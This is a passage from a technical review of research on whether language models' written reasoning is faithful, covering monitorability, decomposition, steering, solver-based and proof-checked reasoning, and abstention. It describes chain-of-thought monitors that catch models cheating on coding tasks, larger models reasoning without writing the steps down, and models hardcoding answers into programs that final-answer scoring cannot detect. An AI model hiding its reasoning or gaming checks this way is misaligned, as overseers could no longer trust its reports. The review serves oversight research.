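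If this pattern holds more widely, enforcement should matter most on hard questions, where a bad step often ruins the answer. Catching a bad step could raise accuracy, and wrongly rejecting a good one could lower it. On easy questions, a developer could change much of the reasoning text without affecting the answer. The evidence is indirect. The models had at most nine billion parameters, Jia and Mu inserted the errors themselves, and they used only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

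### Correct answers with bad reasoning

In the study by Shen and colleagues, experts read the reasoning chains and labelled how faithful each one was. These labels can be compared with whether each answer was correct.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 | 790 |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 393 |
| Total | 794 | 389 | 1,183 |

The experts judged 23% of the chains with correct answers unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. Here faithfulness and accuracy go together, which is the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues saw in their largest models. (Shen and colleagues write that the three groups other than "correct and faithful" make up nearly 40% of the sample. Their counts give 49%.)

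The method may account for some of this association, because the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and contradictions, which also make a wrong answer more likely. The association also did not hold in every comparison of models. On AQuA, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%), but more of its chains were unfaithful (26% against 22%).

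Difficulty also affects the two kinds of measure differently. On LogiQA, the experts found unfaithful reasoning in 18% of chains on easy questions and 38% on hard ones, while Jia and Mu found that answers depend more on the written text when questions are hard. These findings are compatible because a model may follow its chain closely on a hard question even though the chain skips steps or contradicts itself. A claim that reasoning becomes more or less faithful on harder questions is therefore hard to interpret unless the measure is specified.

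In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) gave ten models questions along with the text needed to answer them. Some questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and others came from logic exams. Human annotators then judged whether each reasoning step was grounded, meaning supported by the supplied text. Among reasoning chains with at least one ungrounded step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer (51.6% for the Wikipedia questions and 47.3% for the logic questions).

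We cannot infer from this how often ungrounded reasoning leads to correct answers in ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues built the 437-chain test set to be difficult. Three AI judges had labelled about 160,000 chains, and the test set came from cases where the judges disagreed, so obvious errors are probably rare in it. If obvious errors ruin answers more often than subtle ones do, the rate across all chains would be lower than 49.5%.

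Pham and colleagues also found that the share of ungrounded steps was about 16 percentage points higher on the Wikipedia questions than on the other kind, but task scores were only about 8 points lower. They conclude that ungrounded steps don't lead to a proportional number of wrong answers. This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of question also differ in format and difficulty.

An ungrounded step can still be true and useful, because the annotation rules also count a step as ungrounded if it brings in outside knowledge. Pham and colleagues chose questions that the supplied text can answer by itself, so a model could in principle leave out outside knowledge and still answer correctly. If the text were incomplete, doing so could prevent the model from reaching the right answer.

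### Paying for monitorability with computing time

For more advanced models, much of the evidence concerns monitorability. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured it with 13 evaluations covering health questions, maths and physics problems, and coding tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. GPT-5 Thinking was usually the monitor. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and a monitor that read only the chain did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

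OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the same research, compares the monitorability of models of different sizes. The researchers trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about 100. They gave every model the same kind of reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long a model thinks. They compared models with equal average scores on three benchmarks.

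In general, a smaller model with long reasoning could match the score of a larger model with short reasoning, and the smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor. The larger model does more computation per word, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The smaller model has to write much more text to reach the same score, which takes more computing power overall.

OpenAI calls this drawback a monitorability tax. In an invented example, a large model solves 70% of problems with one unit of computing per problem and 74% with four, while a small model needs four units to solve 70%. Choosing the small model uses three more units per problem than running the large one at low effort. If the large model would also get four units, choosing the small one instead lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. OpenAI uses the term for both the extra computing and the lost accuracy, and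 describes the loss of capability as small.

The developers chose a different model and let it think longer, which raises the cost of every question for whoever runs the model. Unlike with the legibility tax, they did not reward clearer reasoning.

OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparison. All the benchmarks were in subjects close to the training material, so the trade-off might differ on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also leaves out how long users wait for an answer.

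Reinforcement learning did not require the same choice. In two of OpenAI's large training runs from 2025, monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs could still make models harder to monitor.

OpenAI's researchers also asked a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. Reading the model's reasoning about these questions made its original behaviour easier to monitor, especially when it had thought only briefly at first. The questions come after the original answer, so they cannot make it less accurate, and they require only extra computing. The researchers tried only a few kinds of question and describe the results as preliminary.

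### Why these patterns cannot predict the effect of enforcement

In OpenAI's results, the apparent relationship between capability and monitorability depends on what is being compared. A model usually becomes both more capable and easier to monitor when it thinks for longer, but replacing it with a larger model at the same reasoning effort can raise capability while lowering monitorability. Neither comparison involves enforcement, and seeing only one could easily lead someone to the wrong conclusion about enforcement.

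Comparing different models does not show whether training a model to be more faithful would lower its accuracy, because the models also differ in other ways. Suppose a small model is 60% accurate and reasons faithfully on 80% of questions, while a large one is 85% accurate and reasons faithfully on 50%. The large model may be more accurate because it knows more, and less faithful because it needs its written steps less. Training each model to be more faithful could still raise its accuracy by two points or lower it by ten.

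Bentham and colleagues showed that accuracy can also affect the measurement of faithfulness. A difficult question can lead to both a wrong answer and poor reasoning without one causing the other. Pham and colleagues report that rewarding grounded steps during training improved accuracy, which nobody could have inferred from the 49.5% figure.

Counts of individual answers at least put bounds on how much enforcement could change accuracy. In the sample from Shen and colleagues, 66.8% of the answers were correct. Assume, as in the earlier invented example, that enforcement leaves the faithful answers unchanged. Accuracy would fall to 51.1% if enforcement made all 185 correct but unfaithful answers wrong and corrected no others. It would rise to 84.0% if enforcement corrected all 204 wrong and unfaithful answers and made no others wrong. Accuracy would improve as long as the share of those 204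 answers that were corrected was more than about 0.91 times the share of the 185 that became wrong. To measure these shares, researchers have to change how a model reasons and compare its answers to the same questions with and without the change.

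## Experiments with prompts, question decomposition and edits to a model's activations

Developers can try to make a model's reasoning more faithful while keeping it in ordinary language, without using an outside program to run or check it. Some methods control the information available to the model as it writes each step. Others give the model examples or instructions, or edit its activations as it writes.

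### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a method called factored decomposition on a chat model with the same base as Claude 1.3. One of their example questions is whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The method has three stages:

1. Decomposition: the model reads the question and lists simpler subquestions, such as what kind of animal Scooby Doo is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is.
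2. Subquestion answering: the model answers each subquestion in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions. Once it has answered that Scooby Doo is a Great Dane, it can add that to the list and ask how big a Great Dane is. This continues until the model signals that it has enough information.
3. Recomposition: the model sees the original question again, together with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

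If the user adds, "I think the answer is yes," that remark stays in the model's context throughout an ordinary chain of thought, and the model may recall facts that favour it. When the model gets only the question about the size of a pouch, the remark cannot influence its answer. The protection is incomplete because the remark is in the context when the model generates the subquestions and again at recomposition.

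The researchers compared this with four other prompts. The zero-shot prompt contains only the question, the few-shot prompt adds answered examples, and the chain-of-thought prompt adds examples with step-by-step reasoning. Chain-of-thought decomposition also uses subquestions, but the model writes and answers them all in one context. The test used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets covering multi-step factual questions, elementary science and common misconceptions.

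| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | Answers changed by an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 72.8% | 38.7% | – | – |
| Few-shot | 79.7% | 63.1% | – | – |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 64.7% | 10.8 | 9.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 56.5% | 11.7 | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 72.6% | 20.5 | 33.6% |

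The fourth column is the area over the curve in the early-answering test, so a higher number means the answer depended more on the full reasoning.

Writing subquestions in a single context lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points compared with a chain of thought. This is about five questions out of 1,200 and could easily be chance. Mistakes inserted into the reasoning changed three times as many answers as they did with a chain of thought, but a wrong suggestion from the user also lowered accuracy more, by 29.1 points instead of 21.3. So it is unclear whether this format made the reasoning more faithful.

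Moving the subquestions into separate contexts lowered accuracy by another 3.8 points, but the model did better on all three measures of faithfulness in the table. Factored decomposition was less accurate than chain of thought on every dataset, by 3.4 to 5.3 points.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues plotted accuracy against a combined faithfulness score, the average of their measures, each scaled from 0 to 1. Their bias measure also includes a second test, in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was option A. If the worst of the three reasoning methods gets 0 on each measure and the best gets 1, chain of thought scores about 0.13, chain-of-thought decomposition 0.30 and factored decomposition 1. For each 0.1 gain in this score, accuracy falls by about 0.24 points between the first two methods and 0.54 points between the last two. Accuracy therefore fell faster at higher levels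 of faithfulness, although the exact rates depend on weighting the measures equally.

The loss of accuracy also depends on what users write. When the user suggested a wrong answer, factored decomposition was 7.9 points more accurate than chain of thought. The two methods would be equally accurate overall if about 35% of prompts contained a wrong suggestion and the rest contained none.

Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from poor decomposition. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, failed to answer it, and then repeated it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether training models to decompose questions would reduce the trade-off. Nobody appears to have rerun the experiment on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so its figures may not apply to current systems.

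### Separating the choice of evidence from the inference

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, restricted the model's input further to keep its reasoning grounded. They fine-tuned copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for different jobs. One copy takes the question and a numbered list of facts, and selects facts by number. A second copy gets only the selected facts and writes a conclusion that follows from them. Without the question, it cannot fit its conclusion to a convenient answer. The conclusion is added to the list of facts, and the cycle repeats.

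After each cycle, a third copy checks whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If so, it selects the option that best matches the conclusion. If the system reaches its step limit without an answer, it returns "Unknown".

Selecting facts by number prevents the model from inventing evidence. In *Selection-Inference* (2022), an earlier version that relied on prompts, the model often made up facts when it could write its selection freely. The researchers instead had it score the supplied facts and took the highest-scoring one.

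The closest comparison is with a model that is given the question, writes the whole proof at once, and uses the same method to decide when to answer. Creswell and Shanahan tested both systems with and without a search, in which another fine-tuned copy scores several possible next steps and keeps the best.

| System | Logic problems | Science questions | Science questions with irrelevant facts added |
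|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, no search | 79.9% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| Separate selection and inference, no search | 78.3% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| Whole proof, with search | 85.4% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Separate selection and inference, with search | 88.1% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

Without search, the separation lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6.1 points. With search, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points on the logic problems, made almost no difference on the simpler science questions and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when there were irrelevant facts. Its advantage was largest on logic problems that needed five steps, where it scored 63.4%, compared with 56.8% for the whole-proof system.

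The gain in grounding was much larger. With search, the whole-proof system invented facts on 18% of the simpler science questions and 40% of the questions with irrelevant facts. The separated system did so on 1% and 0%, respectively.

Creswell and Shanahan also replaced the facts for the simpler science questions with facts from a different question. An unrestricted model, which wrote its proof and answer together, still got 30.0% right, while the separated system, without search, got 9.4%. Some of the unrestricted model's correct answers therefore probably came from prior knowledge or guessing rather than the supplied facts.

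These results come from 2022 models and from datasets that supplied all the necessary facts, along with correct proofs for training. Most real questions come with neither. Separating the two jobs also cannot guarantee that each conclusion follows logically from the selected facts.

### Giving examples and instructions

A simpler approach is to show the model examples of faithful reasoning. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on questions about algebra, logic and common misconceptions, and measured faithfulness with a version of the early-answering test.

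Ley and colleagues report that examples in the prompt improved faithfulness but often lowered accuracy. The effect looks weaker in their tables. Using the most faithful examples instead of randomly chosen ones raised the faithfulness score in three of nine model-dataset combinations, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two, with an average gain of only 0.01. Accuracy changes ranged from −12 to +9 points, with an average loss of about half a point. Most of the accuracy figures have a margin of about five points either way, so many of these differences could be chance.

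The clearest trade-off was for GPT-4 on questions about common misconceptions. Adding the most faithful examples to the prompt lowered its accuracy from 90% to 81% and raised its faithfulness score only from 0.04 to 0.09.

The researchers also fine-tuned the two smaller models on their own most faithful reasoning. For GPT-3.5, this raised the faithfulness score on logic questions from 0.40 to 0.51 and lowered accuracy from 47% to 43%. Neither figure improved on algebra. For Llama, faithfulness on questions about common misconceptions rose from 0.23 to 0.31, while accuracy barely changed, from 56% to 55%.

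Ley and colleagues describe an accuracy drop of about 20% in that last experiment. However, the drop is relative to a version of Llama trained on correct answers without reasoning, which scored 75%. The faithful examples came from the model itself and could contain wrong answers, so the gap does not isolate the effect of faithfulness on accuracy. On logic questions, training on correct answers alone raised Llama's faithfulness score from 0.41 to 0.65, more than any of the training on its own reasoning did.

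Ley and colleagues judged the problem hard because no method reliably improved faithfulness across models and datasets. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It reports internal evidence from instruction-tuned models that their answer is often determined before they start writing their reasoning. A prompt might then change the explanation without changing how the model reaches its answer.

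Recent experiments with instructions have also had mixed results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested prompts on a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which judged whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. Asking the model to explain why each step was necessary barely changed how much its answers depended on the steps. Asking it to go through the emotional cues one by one raised that measure from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports that more detailed instructions helped some small models but made others less faithful, and that making the instructions still more forceful added little.

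Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also found a large loss of accuracy. The study covered 11 models available in December 2025, including reasoning models. In an experiment on some of them, Mehta added hints that pointed to wrong answers and told the models to check for hints, report any they found and say whether they would follow them. With this instruction, the share of replies that acknowledged the hint rose from 51.4% to 86.4%, but accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. The share that chose the hinted answer rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests the instruction made the hints more prominent. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged.

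The size of this loss is uncertain because Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so some sets may have been harder than others. The measure of acknowledgment is also crude, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint". When the question contained no hint, the same instruction still produced apparent acknowledgments in 68.2% of replies, possibly because the software counted replies that said there were no hints.

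A prompt can also raise accuracy without making a model more faithful. In one example from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-8B had to say where a character would look for a camera lens. With the standard prompt, it wrote 11 steps and chose the wrong place. With a different prompt, it wrote 51 steps, went back to the relevant detail in the story and answered correctly. Across the benchmark, however, such prompts did not reliably bring the models' expressed confidence in line with their actual confidence.

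### Editing activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can compare a model's activations during faithful and unfaithful reasoning, find a direction that separates the two, and shift the activations in that direction as the model writes. This method, called steering, changes neither the prompt nor the model's parameters.

When Ley and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B, faithfulness barely improved and accuracy tended to fall. The best settings also varied by dataset. A newer paper, *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026), reports better results with reasoning models. Steering corrected up to 46% of the unfaithful chains, with "collateral effects" below 5%. The second figure counts chains that steering made worse, so it does not measure lost accuracy.

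Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, measured accuracy when they steered three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on questions with misleading hints. Steering reliably increased how often the model acknowledged hints only in the largest, Gemma-3 12B.

Its biggest improvement was on MMLU exam questions with a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. The share of chains that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89%. Among chains that ended in the hinted answer, the share that did not mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. Accuracy also fell by 7 points, the largest drop in the study, or roughly ten questions on test sets of 129 to 165. The model chose the hinted answer slightly more often, in 35% of cases instead of 32%, which could account for part of the drop.

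On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, steering made Gemma-3 12B acknowledge hints 7 points more often on average across four types of hint. Its accuracy changed by between −1 and +3 points, which shows no clear loss. On the same questions, steering changed the two smaller models' accuracy by between −6 and +4 points, while on average they acknowledged hints about as often as before. Accuracy can evidently change by that much without any gain in faithfulness, so the 7-point loss on MMLU may not be caused by more faithful reasoning.

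## Reasoning that a program runs or a checker verifies

When developers use prompts or edit a model's activations to make its reasoning more faithful, the model still writes the final answer itself, and its reasoning may not support that answer. Developers can prevent this by having a separate program compute the answer. The model translates the question into code or formal logic, and a solver applies fixed rules to that translation, so the written steps determine the answer.

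### One word problem, translated and run

Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a system of this kind. The model first breaks the question into simpler subquestions in English and writes code for each, and a solver then runs the code. Take the lease with a rent of $900 and a deposit of two months' rent, and suppose the first month's rent is also due on moving in. How much does the tenant pay that day? The translation might look like this:

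```
# 1. What is the monthly rent? (stated in the question)
rent = 900
# 2. How much is the deposit? (depends on 1)
deposit = 2 * rent
# 3. How much is due on moving in? (depends on 1 and 2)
total = rent + deposit
```

A Python interpreter runs the code and returns 2,700. If someone changes the first value to 1,000, the answer becomes 3,000. A model that writes its own answer might give the same one despite such a change, as the mistake-insertion tests showed, but the interpreter computes its answer only from the code.

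Lyu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary chain of thought on ten benchmarks and found it more accurate on nine. The relative gains in accuracy were 6.3% on maths word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts, and 21.4% on working out how people in a story are related. A relative gain of 6.3% would raise a baseline of 80%, for example, to about 85%, an increase of 5 percentage points.

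The guarantee does not cover the model's translation of the question into code. If the model mistakenly writes `deposit = 2`, the interpreter returns 902 just as reliably. The program is still faithful in the sense that it produced the answer, but it no longer represents the lease. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a model translate logic problems for a symbolic solver, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the problem formulation is correct. The program also doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did. A user's mistaken suggestion could influence the translation without appearing in the code.

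### When the model solves the problem first

Current reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they write the program, which creates another gap in the guarantee. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by three such models at scheduling, logic-grid and block-stacking problems. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of the chains, they tried out possible values anyway, and 77% of all chains reached a complete answer before the program ran. (A language model labelled the chains, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of paragraphs.)

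Most programs then computed the answer again from scratch, so the extra work was merely wasted. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, took at least part of the answer from the chain. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to seat Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A proper program states these rules and searches for an arrangement that satisfies them. A hardcoded program prints an arrangement the model has already worked out, so its answer is no more trustworthy than the chain of thought.

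Forty-seven programs were hardcoded. In the 19 cases where the chain's answer was wrong, so was the program's. In the 26 cases where the chain's answer was correct, the program passed the test, so scoring final answers could not reveal the hardcoding. Another 88 programs fixed some of the values in advance, and 28 arranged the search so that it would find the chain's answer.

Warning the models against solving the problem in the chain reduced this by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues then replaced the values in the problem with placeholders and gave the program the real values only when it ran. In the lease problem, the model would see a rent of R and a deposit of N months, and would have to write `total = R + N * R`. This removed 97% of the solving in the chain without lowering accuracy. The stricter rule therefore restored most of the guarantee, at least for problems that a model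 can formalize without knowing the values.

### What exact computation adds and translation costs

A solver can help by replacing a model's error-prone calculation with an exact one. It can also hurt if the model mistranslates the question, writes code that doesn't run, or needs to express something the formal language cannot. The net effect depends on how well the model already solves the problem in words.

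In Amonkar and colleagues' results, the program searched for its own answer in 84 cases where the chain's answer was wrong, and it found a correct one in 27 of them (32%). It also searched independently in roughly 1,090 cases where the chain's answer was correct. It was correct in at least 93% of these, so it turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most about 76. By this rough comparison, the solver may have corrected fewer answers than it made wrong for these models.

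That comparison leaves out 209 attempts that produced no output. Many came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose programs for the Z3 constraint solver called functions that Z3 doesn't have. Programs crashed 25% of the time when the chain of thought contained no trial solving, and 12% of the time when it did. Amonkar and colleagues could not rule out that working through a problem helps a model write code that runs. The model also has to convert some content before the solver can use it. For example, the planning language in their block-stacking task could not express numerical constraints, so the model had to turn them into other kinds of facts in its chain of thought.

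*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) more clearly separates the benefit of checking from the accuracy lost in translation to formal statements. Its system, EG-VAR, answers questions about tables with the help of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. For a question such as how many more goals Brazil scored on average than Italy, the system needs a formal statement of what counts as an answer, called the goal. The model then looks up values with tools that record every result, and proposes an answer with a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid and the data came from a recorded lookup. If Lean rejects the proof, the model can try again until it runs out of attempts, and then the system declines to answer.

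Ren tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 claims about tables.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model with the table only | 107 (89.2%) |
| Model with the same tools, no proof | 114 (95.0%) |
| EG-VAR with the correct goal supplied | 120 (100%) |
| EG-VAR with the model writing the goal | 101 (84.2%) |

When the correct goal was supplied, proof checking added six correct answers. When the model had to write the goal itself, the system lost 19 correct answers and did worse than the same tools without a proof. Ren attributes four of the 19 to a wrong goal, five to ambiguous claims and two to errors in the benchmark's own answers. In the other eight cases, the system declined to answer or the model gave up. Even if the ambiguous claims and benchmark errors count as correct, the total is only 108. Claude Opus was slightly better at writing goals and got 105 right.

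The perfect score in the third row also reflects how Ren chose the test claims. An automated pipeline selected unambiguous claims and wrote a formal goal for each, so the set excludes claims that the system could not express.

Proof checking helped more when the table contradicted what the model had learned in training. In one test, Ren changed entries drastically, such as setting Italy's GDP to $50. Sonnet followed the table on 16 of 20 questions with tools alone and on all 20 with EG-VAR, even when it wrote the goals itself. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got all 20 right with tools alone, so the gain does not hold for every model.

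A rigid output format might also lower accuracy by itself. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a structured format such as JSON, although the format sometimes helped on classification tasks. Part of the loss occurred because, on one task, GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before it had reasoned. The company .txt reran several of the tasks with revised prompts and found that structured output did slightly better than free text. The company develops software for structured output and so has an interest in that result, but the order of the fields is still a flaw in the original comparison. A developer can avoid this problem by letting the model reason in words first and then translating the reasoning into the required format.

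### Checking a chain written in words

Several recent systems take that approach and check the translated steps. In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) describe one that works as follows:

1. The model answers the question with a numbered chain of thought.
2. A second model reads only the question and lists the facts, assumptions and constraints. Because it hasn't seen the chain, it cannot omit a constraint to make the chain look valid.
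3. The second model translates the chain into formal steps, each with a list of the earlier facts and steps it relies on.
4. A program checks that these references are valid, recalculates the arithmetic, and tests any constraint written as a formula, such as "the robot never enters this cell". A language model judges whatever the program can't check, including whether each deduction follows and whether the conclusion fits the steps.
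5. If a check fails, the model gets an error report that identifies the step and revises its answer.

The system allows up to five revisions. If it reaches the limit, it returns the latest answer anyway, so it never declines to answer. Each cell in the table below shows accuracy without checking, followed by accuracy with it.

| Model | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Robot planning | Kinship stories |
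|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3% → 26.7% | 8.7% → 36.3% | 36.7% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 53.3% → 80.0% | 40.0% → 78.0% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 83.3% → 90.0% | 60.3% → 89.3% | 36.0% → 70.0% |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, but the gains in the first two rows are not due to checking alone. Qwen3-Next Thinking did the translating and auditing for all three models, so the weaker models also got help from a stronger one. Only the last row uses the same model throughout. The gain there is two problems out of 30 on AIME and 29 percentage points over 300 trials on planning.

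The checked system also used far more computing time. Zhong and colleagues compared it with Chain-of-Verification, a simpler method in which a model writes and answers questions about its own draft, but not with a model that makes several attempts and takes the most common answer. With Qwen3-Next Thinking, Chain-of-Verification scored 86.7% on AIME, 70.0% on planning and 70.3% on the kinship stories, so formal checking had a clear advantage only on planning.

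The researchers also replaced the mechanical checks with a language model's judgements. Accuracy on AIME fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, the same as with no checking. On planning problems, accuracy fell by 7 points in medium worlds and 5 in large ones, but rose by a point in small ones. This version still averaged about 87% across the three sizes, compared with 60% for the unchecked model, so most of the planning gain seems to come from feedback and revision, and less from exact computation. In the kinship stories, mechanical checks covered only 2.8% of the calculation steps and 0.8% of the constraints.

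*Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) uses only prompts to check premises before the model reasons from them. The model lists the facts it needs to answer a question, then labels each one as supported by the question or missing. It must answer using only the supported facts. If an essential fact is missing, it should give a conditional answer or explain why it can't give an exact one.

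On three sets of maths word problems, Mistral 7B scored 48%, 64% and 74% with this method, 4 to 8 points higher than with an ordinary chain of thought. Phi-3.5, a stronger model, gained only slightly. The gain of up to 45 points cited in the abstract comes from a comparison with self-consistency, which takes the most common of 20 answers and did unusually badly here. DeepSeek 7B's scores also look odd, at 90% on GSM8K but 52% on MultiArith, whose problems are usually easier.

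Abdaljalil and colleagues also claim better faithfulness in their abstract, but they report only accuracy in their experiments. They prove that no unsupported premise can enter the reasoning if the audit is perfect and the answer depends only on the premises that pass. In practice, the small model that writes the premises also audits them, and a prompt cannot force it to ignore a premise it has just written.

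VeriCoT, a 2025 system, relies more on a solver to check reasoning. It translates each step into first-order logic, identifies the premises the step needs from the source text, common knowledge or earlier steps, and uses the solver to check whether the step follows from them. In the reported experiments, chains that passed were more likely to end in a correct answer, and using failed checks as feedback raised accuracy. A language model still judges whether the premises are acceptable, so part of the check depends on model judgement, as in VeryTrace.

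### Answering fewer questions

A checked system can also withhold any answer it fails to verify. Suppose a baseline answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 80 right, while a checked version answers 70 and gets 67 right. The checked version has a coverage of 70%. Its accuracy is 67/100, or 67%, over all questions, and 67/70, or 95.7%, over those it answered. The two figures are related by

final-answer accuracy = coverage × accuracy on answered questions,

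or 0.67 = 0.70 × 0.957. A developer could truthfully report that accuracy fell by 13 points or that it rose by 15.7.

If the checker withholds answers but never changes them, it must have withheld 13 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. The final accuracy depends on what the system does with those 30 questions. If it shows the original answers labeled "unverified", accuracy stays at 80%, and users can still see which 70 answers are more reliable. If it retries the 30 questions, it needs to get at least 14 right to beat the baseline.

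A system that withholds some answers can still be less accurate on the rest than the baseline. When Sonnet wrote its own goals in the EG-VAR experiment, the system gave no answer to 8 of the 120 claims. It was right on 101 of the other 112 (90.2%), while the same model with unchecked tools was right on 95.0% of all 120.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) let developers choose the coverage. Their system breaks a scientific claim or question into conditions, some marked as critical. A separate model scores how strongly the evidence supports each condition and how strongly it contradicts it. The system's confidence is the largest difference between these two scores among the critical conditions. It abstains if this is below a threshold the developers choose, so a higher threshold means lower coverage.

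Across six models and two scientific benchmarks, accuracy varied only modestly when the systems answered every question, but letting them abstain substantially reduced the error rate when they still answered a moderate share of the questions. A weakness of this confidence measure is that it stays at 0.95 when one condition has a difference of 0.95 and another has no evidence. On biomedical yes-or-no questions, the system can then answer "yes" even though one critical condition is unsupported.

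### Rejecting sound steps and accepting unsound ones

In the example with 100 questions, the checker rejected 13 of the 80 correct answers and accepted 3 of the 20 wrong ones. A stricter checker would usually accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off mathematically for individual reasoning steps. They call accepting an incorrect step a "soundness error" and rejecting a correct one a "completeness error".

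They argue that rejecting a correct step is often less harmful than accepting an incorrect one, because the system can ask the model to try again after a rejection, whereas later steps will build on an accepted mistake. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model writes a correct next step 30% of the time. Without a checker, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Now suppose a checker examines each attempt, and the model keeps trying until one passes.

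| Checker | Average attempts per step | Chance that all ten steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3.3 | 100% |
| Rejects half of correct steps, accepts no wrong ones | 6.7 | 100% |
| Rejects no correct steps, accepts 10% of wrong ones | 2.7 | 12% |

In the last row, the checker accepts a tenth of the wrong steps, so an accepted step is correct with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%, and only about 12% of ten-step chains (0.81^10) have every step correct. Rejecting half of the correct steps does less harm, because it only doubles the work.

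This arithmetic assumes that the checker's mistakes are random and that the model can try as often as it needs to. If the checker always rejects a certain kind of correct step, perhaps because its formal language cannot express that kind of step, retrying it won't help, and the system must find a different route or give up. In systems that ask for a revision, such as VeryTrace, a false rejection could also lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

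Avoiding every soundness error can also mean rejecting many correct steps. Balcan and colleagues consider a checker that learns from a series of examples and has a fixed limit on soundness errors. If the limit is zero, it has to reject any step that might be wrong. In some of their examples, allowing one more soundness error prevents an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors. The result is theoretical and applies to checkers that learn, so it doesn't establish the right limit for any particular system. It suggests, though, that a developer who tolerates no false acceptances may lose much more coverage than one who tolerates a few. The same tradeoff applies to the learned verifiers in prover-verifier games.

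Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace on reasoning chains for grade-school maths problems. It accepted 9.7% of the flawed chains and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. If 80 of 100 chains were sound, it would reject about 9 of them and accept about 2 of the 20 flawed ones. A system that withheld an answer whenever VeryTrace rejected its chain would answer about 73 of the 100 questions, with sound reasoning on 97% of those. Both error rates might be higher on harder material, where errors are less obvious.

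False rejections do more direct damage when the system doesn't try again. Audit-of-Understanding discards any premise that fails the audit. In the lease problem, an audit that discarded "the deposit is two months' rent" would leave the model with no supported way to reach $2,700. Abdaljalil and colleagues derive a limit on how much wrongly discarding premises can raise the error rate. For each premise, they multiply how often a correct solution needs it, how often the audit wrongly discards it, and how much its absence can raise the error rate. If half of the questions need a premise, the audit wrongly discards it 10% of the time, and its absence raises the error rate by up to 60 points, the overall error rate rises by at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 60, or 3 points.

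## Training models to write solutions that others can check

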